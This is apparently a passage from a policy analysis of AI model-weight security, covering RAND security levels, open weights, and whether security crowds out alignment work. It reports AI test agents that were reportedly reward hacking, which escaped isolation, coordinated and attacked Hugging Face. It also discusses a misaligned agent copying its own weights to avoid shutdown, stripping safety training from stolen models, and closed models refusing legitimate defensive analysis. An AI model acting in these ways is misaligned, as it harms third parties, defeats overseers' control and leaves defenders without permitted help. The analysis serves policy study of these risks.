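The point about counting is correct and is a good reason to include general laws in any future study, but it explains less well what lawmakers write. Old laws protect assets too. A thief who breaks into a company's servers and copies its weights already risks prosecution for computer crime and theft of trade secrets. The EU had extensive laws on data protection and product safety, and still added duties on AI in hiring and lending. Biden's order had long passages on civil rights, even though American law in that area was already well developed.

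Misaligned AI is the hardest case for the view that new documents fill gaps in old law. Lawsuits mostly come after an injury, and the victim has to show who caused it, which is difficult when a developer's own agents cause the injury without instructions. If the view were right, many new documents should discuss this problem, but very few of the federal ones do. The view works much better for distillation, which intellectual property law covers poorly.

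### Telling the explanations apart

Neither the AI Action Plan nor Executive Order 14409 sets a binding minimum standard for guarding model weights, and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would only have the NSA write a guide. The lack of a standard helps distinguish between some of these explanations. Rivalry with China doesn't explain it, because a government worried mainly about Chinese spies should want a standard. A lack of tools or legal authority doesn't explain it either, because the tools exist for at least the ordinary measures and Congress has the power to require them. Companies' interest in avoiding the cost does explain it, but so does a general dislike of regulation.

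None of the five explanations includes that dislike, and it may matter a great deal. Between January and May 2025, the government abandoned its control on exporting weights, although the rivalry with China, the available tools and the export statutes had hardly changed. The obvious difference was the president. His officials may have listened to different companies, or they may have sincerely believed that selling American technology widely was the best way to stay ahead.

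Lobbying and rivalry are especially hard to separate because companies cite national security when they ask for help. Stigler's question about cheaper measures rules out security as the reason for the government's 25% share of some chip sales to China, but not as a reason for the rest of the policy.

Governments often differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell from a comparison why their documents have different priorities. California's law concentrates on harm, which could be because the state has no rivalry with China to manage or because it has no power to control exports. The EU and the United States also differ in their laws, industries and foreign policies.

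Comparing drafts of the same document would provide better evidence. Executive Order 14409, for example, gives the government much less time with new models than an early draft did. Records of who asked for that change, and when, could show whether officials gave way to the companies or had already decided on a shorter period.

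## How does securing model weights help to prevent harm?

A rule on securing model weights can protect the public even if the people who wrote it cared only about national advantage. Whether it does depends on what a thief could do with the weights that they couldn't do without stealing them.

### From a stolen model to an injured person

The most direct danger is misuse, because a thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests. In an early demonstration, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

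Theft also takes away time the developer could spend on safety. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and its closest rival needs until July to build an equal one. The developer can spend several of those months on testing and safeguards and still be first. If the rival steals the weights in February, the developer may have to choose between a hasty release and watching a less careful rival use the same model. A secure lead gives the developer time to be careful, though it doesn't guarantee caution, and some people argue that security encourages racing.

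Pauses depend on security for the same reason. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, announced in November 2026, keeps those models away from criminals only as long as nobody steals them. An agreement among several developers to stop training would be just as vulnerable to theft, because anyone who copied the most advanced model could continue training it.

A misaligned AI agent working on its developer's computers might also try to copy its own weights to machines that the developer doesn't control, where nobody could shut it down. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat this as a form of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force. They say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states, which makes sense, since a limit on how fast data can leave a building applies no matter who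 is sending it. The draft doesn't yet include any measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

Such barriers only stop a model's weights from being copied elsewhere. A model would need an internet connection and hacking skill to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't need to copy itself.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for evidence of real attacks. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. These range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to tampering with equipment before an AI company buys it, picking up signals that leak from its hardware, and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

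The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The estimates cover single operations, so a company that faces many attempts is in more danger than they suggest. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, for example, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one theft:

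1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of defence | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No number set | Multi-factor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | No number set | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
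| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | 2 | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 | Weights on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. It keeps the weights in central storage and lets very few people access them. Those people use the model through software that makes it hard to copy, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team tries to break in, sometimes acting as a disloyal employee. The company also checks its suppliers, including its air conditioner supplier.

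SL5 is much more disruptive. Except for copies serving customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Guards supervise everyone who enters the area, and the company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. If a fault stops an important service, engineers can't plug in an outside device to fix it. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

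Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen through a forgotten second copy. The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

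### Where companies stand and what SL5 would cost

The reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes the reviews. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 article, also put frontier developers at roughly SL3, but gave no source. It is more specific about individual measures. For example, it says that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

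The same article lists several lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into its Mythos Preview model on the day the model's limited release began. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can cut off access. But contractors are one of the routes in RAND's catalogue, and a company that can't control them will struggle to reach SL4.

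A company's security can also become inadequate even if the company changes nothing. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the latest models may rival some of the most sophisticated hackers. If criminals can use such models, defences that stopped them in 2024 may not stop them now.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier developers doesn't reach Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months. They are planning for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company can't add these quickly.

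The draft could severely affect research. It requires anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, to run inside a "weight enclave" confined to one facility. Large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical drives. Developers that train one model across several distant data centres might have to stop doing so, or exchange updates only once a day.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, proposes a two- to three-year national effort to develop what full-scale SL5 facilities would need. He estimates that the facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that the effort wouldn't in itself slow AI progress, since companies could leave the strictest measures switched off until they needed them. He gives no figure for how much research would slow once those measures were switched on.

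The draft standard is mainly for protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force meets its schedule, SL5 could arrive at about the same time as the models that need it, or later.

Nevo also explains why companies won't buy this much security on their own. A developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't fall in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to buy some protection, but probably less than the potential victims need. A rule that requires more can count as harm prevention even though it protects the companies' property.

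### Does theft make other safety work pointless?

Some AI safety researchers make the much stronger claim that if the leading developer can't keep its most dangerous models from people who will use them carelessly, almost nothing else it does for safety will matter. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters and account checks, and has no obligation to copy the developer's methods for supervising a model that might be misaligned. By this reasoning, it is much easier to make a model that is safe for a careful company to run than one that is safe for somebody to steal.

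*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that weight theft and misalignment are much larger problems than misuse through a company's own service, and that companies are much less prepared for them.

Some safety properties could survive a theft, however. A thief has little reason to make a well-aligned model pursue goals of its own, since that would endanger the thief too. The thief may well retrain it to help with crimes, so its alignment with society's values is less likely to last than its tendency to do what its operator wants. It might also help to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself ("unlearning"), such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because the thief would then have to put the knowledge back. It is uncertain how well this would work against a determined thief.

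There are two other reasons a stolen model might do limited harm. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies of the model, while its owner can run many, including some for defence. And if the companies most likely to deploy a dangerous model are already moving as fast as they can, a theft adds one more careless user to the several that already exist, which makes things worse, but perhaps not by much.

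Most safeguards against misuse work only while the developer controls the weights, so their value depends on preventing theft. But security can't make a misaligned model safe for its owner, and plenty of harm comes from models that nobody stole, so it is too strong to claim that nothing else matters.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that states will get the weights whatever companies do, or that stopping them would cost too much. He takes their reasons seriously. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and states will spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around $1 billion. A company only months ahead of its competitors also couldn't accept a measure that cut its research speed by, say, 50%, though Brundage thinks most individual measures would slow research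 much less.

His answer is for companies to protect fewer things. They can't keep every good idea secret, but they could keep the weights of their most important models in something like a vault that lets only approved kinds of traffic in and out. He points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists while keeping the weapons ready for use. Companies also guard the private keys that secure much of the internet, which billions of people rely on every day.

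Neither comparison is exact. A private key is tiny and can stay inside one device, while a popular model runs on thousands of chips at once. Brundage wants governments and donors to help make models easier to secure by funding confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is working on it, and secure designs that any company could adopt instead of inventing its own. He would consider this a success if stealing a model cost much more than building an equal one. That should deter a commercial rival, but a state that is short of chips or time might still pay.

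In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower target, calling for enough security to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak a model out of principle. This is close to RAND's SL3. They consider security against superpowers implausible. Reaching that level could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies.

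Hendrycks and colleagues also think extreme secrecy could be dangerous, because their strategy relies on the threat of sabotage between states. A project that rivals could neither watch nor disrupt might frighten them into attacking early. They add that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then get the model and are far more likely than a superpower to create biological weapons.

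Hendrycks and colleagues and Brundage both think companies can't keep research ideas fully secret, and much of the disruption that Hendrycks and colleagues fear comes from moving or removing staff to protect those ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) supports them by identifying 44 ways to steal such ideas. A state with enough chips could use stolen ideas to train its own model, but a terrorist group couldn't, so guarding weights alone should work better against terrorists than against a major state.

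The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to want both technical defences and threats of retaliation. They ranked priorities for AI security by importance, putting a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

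### What if free models are only months behind?

The main objection is that people who want a model without safeguards may not need to steal one. If an equally capable open-weight model will be available in a few months, they can wait and download it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much time security might preserve. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, and an equal open-weight model appears six months later. With weak security, there is a 60% chance that a thief copies the weights after one month. Strong security cuts that chance to 10%. If the theft fails, the thief waits for the open-weight model. The average delay that security adds is:

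(reduction in the chance of theft) × (months until the free model − months until the theft)

(0.6 − 0.1) × (6 − 1) = 2.5 months

Security delays the thief by five months half the time and changes nothing the rest of the time. The average doesn't show this split. The table shows what happens when only the date of the free model changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Hypothetical case | Free model appears after | Average delay for the thief |
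|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| Open-weight developers are closer behind | 3 months | 1 month |
| The developer keeps its model private for four months, and the free model comes six months after release | 10 months | 4.5 months |
| Nobody publishes an equal model for two years | 24 months | 11.5 months |

The starting example is close to one current estimate. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones and says the gap has stayed near that size for several years. The figure is rough, but observers' ratings of Kimi K3 fit it. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so a thief who got into their systems could gain more than the public gap suggests.

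Competitors could use distillation to narrow a developer's lead without stealing its weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. This could have made it cheaper to train a competing model. A developer that guards its weights but leaves such routes open may still lose much of its lead.

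How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. It can help a great deal in cybersecurity, because software companies can use a powerful model to find and patch flaws before criminals get a similar one. Executive Order 14409's plan for early access by trusted partners relies on such a head start. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures both take longer, so a delay of two or three months would probably achieve little.

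The value of keeping model weights secret therefore depends on what other developers are allowed to publish. This became a public dispute in July 2026, when Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other organisations signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Supporters argue that criminals will get such models anyway, and that everybody else should have them for defence. They also value the independence of owning a model that no company can restrict or withdraw. Anthropic didn't sign. It said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

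*Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position. It argues that if the best closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people about dangerous open-weight models and help them prepare. It also expects governments to restrict open-weight models quickly once criminals do serious damage with them. Relying on that response is plausible for hacking, where the first disasters would probably be limited, but much riskier for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be very large. The essay acknowledges that risk but considers it unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather avoid the risk, and want an international agreement against publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

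### When guarding weights protects the public

Securing a model's weights prevents the most harm when the model has dangerous capabilities that no freely available model has. The security has to be in place by the time training ends, because someone could steal the weights before the model is released. Once anyone can freely download an equally capable model, securing the weights protects little beyond the owner's investment. Both the January 2025 export framework and the EU code make exceptions for this situation.

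How much security is enough depends on who would do the harm. SL3 may be adequate for now to keep a model from terrorists who would use it to make a biological weapon, though it will become less so as AI tools improve. SL3 is far too weak to stop a rival state from taking a model that can automate AI research, and even SL5 would not stop the state from stealing the ideas behind the model.

When security delays others from getting a model, somebody also has to use that time to strengthen defenses. A developer that spends a five-month lead selling access to its model, while hospitals and utilities still run unpatched software, has mostly protected its own revenue. Security also does nothing to protect the public from the company that holds the weights. If that company is the most reckless one in the industry, keeping the weights from everyone else may prevent some misuse, but the greatest danger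 still comes from the company itself.

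## Can securing model weights crowd out alignment work?

Crowding out means that one aim gets less money, staff, text or authority because another gets more. Guarding model weights could crowd out alignment work in several ways. Governments and companies might spend money on security that would otherwise have gone to alignment researchers. Institutes set up to study safety might turn to security instead. Secrecy might keep outside researchers away from the models they want to study. Governments and companies might also be more tempted to race for a lead that nobody can steal.

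### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, shows a problem that securing model weights does not address. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

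OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led the company to the agents, which had also broken into several other services.

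Perfect security for model weights would not have stopped the attack, because nobody had stolen any weights and the agents did not need to copy their own. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much either. A limit of one megabyte per second would make stealing a large model take weeks, but a 10-kilobyte command would still get through in a hundredth of a second.

Stricter isolation might have worked, since agents confined to an isolated SL5 network would have had no route to Hugging Face. OpenAI has added stronger sandboxes, and it now also monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely.

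Isolation doesn't address why the agents attacked. METR found that they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's own report attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward its training taught it to seek. The problem was worst when agents had a lot of time to spend on a very hard task. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22%. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

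The incident is a strong argument for alignment work but poor evidence of crowding out. It would be evidence of crowding out if OpenAI had neglected its agents' behaviour because it was focused on securing its weights. The reviews reported in December placed its security at or just below SL3, so overspending on weight security seems an unlikely explanation for the incident.

### Budgets and staff

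The two aims could compete most obviously for money, and the clearest public figures are for export enforcement. Funded positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the bureau's budget at $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and its request for 2027 at $450 million. The request would pay for 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Funding for enforcement alone would grow from $122 million to $301 million, according to Torres Trade Law.

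The official reasons for this growth concern national advantage. The U.S. Government's budget for 2027 cites "the theft of American innovation by malign actors". The bureau's head told a House committee in July that the bureau's mission is to protect "the crown jewels of the American economy" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

The American bureau's request of $450 million for a single year is more than 20 times the size of the Alignment Project, a public fund of about £15 million for outside alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. But the $450 million is not a budget for protecting AI, because the bureau also enforces controls on many goods that have nothing to do with AI. GAO found that the bureau used its recent increases mainly to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of technology supply chains.

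Agencies may also receive less than they request. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and Congress gave it about 78% of that.

Even a huge gap between two budgets doesn't show that one grew at the other's expense. The British fund and the American bureau draw on different treasuries. The bureau wants 290 more export enforcement agents in the United States, few of whom would otherwise have done alignment research. This is less clear for the 38 specialised engineers it also wants.

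Competition for money is most plausible inside the US Commerce Department. It contains both the export bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre. Congress funds both through the same annual appropriations bill. If the bill's total stays fixed, an extra $215 million for export enforcement has to come from something else in it. That need not be AI testing, because the bill also covers the Justice Department and NASA.

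Some advocates want more of both. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which also campaigns for AI safeguards, published a letter urging Congress to grant the bureau's increase. But the letter cites "America's technological edge and national security", the same reasons officials give.

Companies may now spend more on evaluating AI than governments do. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Their combined investment would be about $400 million a year, nearly as much as the export bureau's entire budget request. The work includes alignment assessments, attempts to make models misbehave and tests of safeguards. The companies could change their plans, and the money would cover much more than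 alignment. Still, the planned investment is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about theft has deprived all other work of resources.

Whether security takes money from a company's alignment work depends on which budget pays for it. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Taking this from a fixed safety budget would leave nothing for alignment, but a company that treated it as part of the cost of building data centres might not cut alignment at all. Security and alignment are more likely to compete for engineers' time and computing power, which are harder to expand quickly.

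### The renamed institutes

The British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Critics can reasonably see this as a visible case of crowding out, since institutes created to study safety are now named for something else.

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here mostly means protecting third parties and has little to do with guarding AI companies' property. The work on discrimination that lost priority was also a form of harm prevention.

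The institute started the Alignment Project five months after the change. It also studied whether developers can build lasting safeguards into models that anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the institute's 2025 finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. This record is the opposite of what crowding out would produce, although the institute might have done even more alignment work under its old remit.

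The American institute is a more mixed case. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But the department also told it to assess foreign rivals' AI and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. The last task protects American companies and has no obvious connection to preventing theft or harm.

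In September 2025 the centre compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that DeepSeek's performed worse and that agents built on them were easier to hijack. Such a test helps the US compete with China, and it also warns users about a real danger. The staff hours the centre spends on each kind of work would be a better guide to its priorities than its name.

### How secrecy limits outside research

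Some alignment research requires only a chatbot account, but interpretability researchers need the weights because they have to measure what happens inside the network. The more tightly a company guards its weights, the fewer outsiders can do this work on its best models. If a company kept its weights in an enclave like the one in the draft SL5 standard, a university researcher would need access to the building or have to settle for an open-weight model.

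Testing a finished model from outside is a poor substitute for embedding evaluators in the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack happened long before any release, so tests on the final version of a model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every internal use of the model. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual.

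Since autumn 2026, companies have answered this objection by giving selected outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team of six publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its outside assessors.

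The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its arrangement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own. The table also includes METR's earlier visit to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
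| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site, with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and allowed 30 direct quotations of agents' reasoning |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

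Goodfire's role is most relevant to the worry about interpretability, because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of this. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

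Giving outside reviewers access to internal company information has already produced disagreement that the public would not otherwise have heard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

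The public can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

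Anthropic's reason is hard to place in the two-question table because slowing other developers protects Anthropic's commercial lead but might also protect the public, if those developers are less careful or if everyone benefits from slower progress. An outsider would need to see the redacted passages to judge which aim mattered more.

These restrictions mostly protect know-how. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic mentions commercially sensitive facts about computing and training. Neither concern has much to do with someone copying the weights. A company could secure its weights and still publish nearly everything METR wanted to say, so Brundage's advice to guard weights heavily and give up on keeping every idea secret would also hinder outside research less.

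Good security can make a company more willing to let outsiders study its models. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, where they can examine unreleased models without taking copies with them. A company that couldn't control what visitors took could more easily justify refusing them access.

The larger weakness is that companies choose whom to invite. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. METR admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced judgement calls in its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR stands by its findings, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to consider future invitations.

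METR's list of what investigators need goes well beyond six days on site. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list includes running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that repeating a result matters too. Other scientists can't repeat an analysis if most of the evidence is secret.

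### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes argues more broadly that limits on open-weight models may move risk somewhere less visible instead of reducing it. Most countries can't train an advanced model. He cites research that found large public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the kind of chips AI needs. For everyone else, downloading a model is one of the few ways to control one. If governments block downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial tools, smugglers and suppliers outside Western rules.

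Gomes also thinks restriction is misdirected. Users can retrain a closed model to remove its safeguards, which is the usual fear about open-weight models. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. Gomes would rather put controls in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running, and have an international body oversee them.

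His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither fact shows that restrictions increased the total danger. To show that, he would need to compare the harm done by people who got around a rule with the harm the rule prevented. The closed-model example is also less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI can screen training examples or shut the service down, which no developer can do with a model already on other people's computers.

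The Hugging Face attack is a better example for his side. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the company first asked Anthropic's closed models to help analyse the break-in. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers of closed models could fix this by loosening restrictions for approved defenders, but a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for approval.

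Gomes is writing about limits on publishing and using models, not about protecting a closed model from theft. A company can secure its own weights while others publish theirs, and alignment researchers can study the published models. Their work would be at risk if governments extended weight security into a ban on open weights. Researchers outside the big companies could then examine the internals of advanced models only by invitation.

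### Does a lead that nobody can steal encourage racing?

Suppose two states are racing to build the most capable AI. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead, and losing isn't a disaster. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both states have more reason to hurry and less reason to spend time on alignment.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that being the only state with the model is worth 100, both having it is worth 50 to each, and being the only one without it is worth 0. If the loser has a 60% chance of stealing the model, the expected values are:

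winning: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

losing: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 50 = 30

The incentive to win is the difference in value between winning and losing, which is 40. If both sides improve their security enough to cut the chance of theft to 10%, winning is worth 95 and losing is worth 5, so the difference rises to 90.

| Who has strong security | One state's reason to win | Its rival's reason to win |
|---|---|---|
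| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Only the first state | 65 | 65 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

In the middle row, where only one state protects its weights, its rival also has more reason to race, because the rival can no longer count on stealing the other's model if it loses the race.

The argument holds only if four conditions are met. First, theft has to be the main way to catch up. If a rival can distil the model, steal the ideas behind it or download something similar six months later, the winner's lead will be short even if its weights are secure. Second, both states have to believe that the security works. Third, they must care a lot about being ahead of each other, since a state that mainly wants better medicines loses little when its rival has the model too. Fourth, they must be able to go faster. A developer that already spends all the money and computing power it can get can't speed up in response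 to a bigger prize.

Fear of theft can also make a developer rush, since it has little reason to slow down for safety tests if it expects to lose its lead anyway.

These two effects are strongest at different times. Before anyone is ahead, security raises the reward for taking the lead. Once a company has a clear lead, security lets it slow down with less risk of losing that lead. Security is therefore most likely to encourage racing when competitors are close together, as the leading American companies are now, because none of them has a lead that would let it slow down.

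The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the racing effect is modest. AI companies have raced for years with weights that a capable state could probably steal, so the risk of theft can't have been holding them back much. Nevo also argues that they buy too little security, when they should have been eager to pay for it if they put such a high value on a lead that nobody could steal. In November 2026 Anthropic announced its pause in releasing new advanced models even though outside reviews rated its defences well below what would stop a major state. That pause covers general release, not all research, so it is better evidence of caution with products than of the pace of development. States might also respond more strongly than companies, because they care more about relative power.

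### What would show that one aim replaces the other

Neither spending figures for a single year nor shares of a budget can show whether security spending crowds out alignment work. Suppose a new rule makes a company double its security spending from $100 million to $200 million. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes for its alignment team.

| Alignment spending before | After | Same period at similar companies without the rule | What it suggests |
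|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $80 million | From $50 million to $80 million | The two aims grew together |
| $50 million | $55 million | From $50 million to $80 million | Security slowed the growth of alignment work |
| $50 million | $30 million | From $50 million to $30 million | Something else caused the cut |

Only the second row is a case of crowding out, even though alignment spending rose there. In the first row, alignment's share of the combined spending fell from 33% to 29%, but a smaller share alone is not crowding out. In the third, alignment spending fell sharply, but it fell everywhere, so the security rule did not cause the drop.

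Similar companies not bound by the rule are hard to find, because there are so few frontier developers and most laws apply to all of them at once. The EU code exempts closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, so the release of a strong open-weight model can suddenly free some developers from the security requirements while others remain bound. If the freed companies then hired more alignment researchers than the others did, that would suggest that security work competes with alignment work. This comparison would require companies to disclose their staffing by team and date, and some exempt companies would keep up their security anyway to protect their own investment.

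To check for crowding out in government, one could compare the Commerce Department's budget lines for AI testing and export enforcement over several years. Cuts to testing in years when enforcement grew would suggest crowding out, if they were larger than changes in the overall budget could explain. Staff hours would help too, since an institute can keep the same budget while moving its people from studying misaligned models to assessing Chinese ones.

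Every embedded evaluator could publish how many of its access requests the company refused, how long approval took and what reasons the company gave. Transluce has already promised to publish some of this. A rising number of refusals on grounds of weight security would be good evidence that protecting models was hindering the study of them. If companies mostly cited trade secrets, the obstacle would be commercial confidentiality, and relaxing weight security would not remove it.
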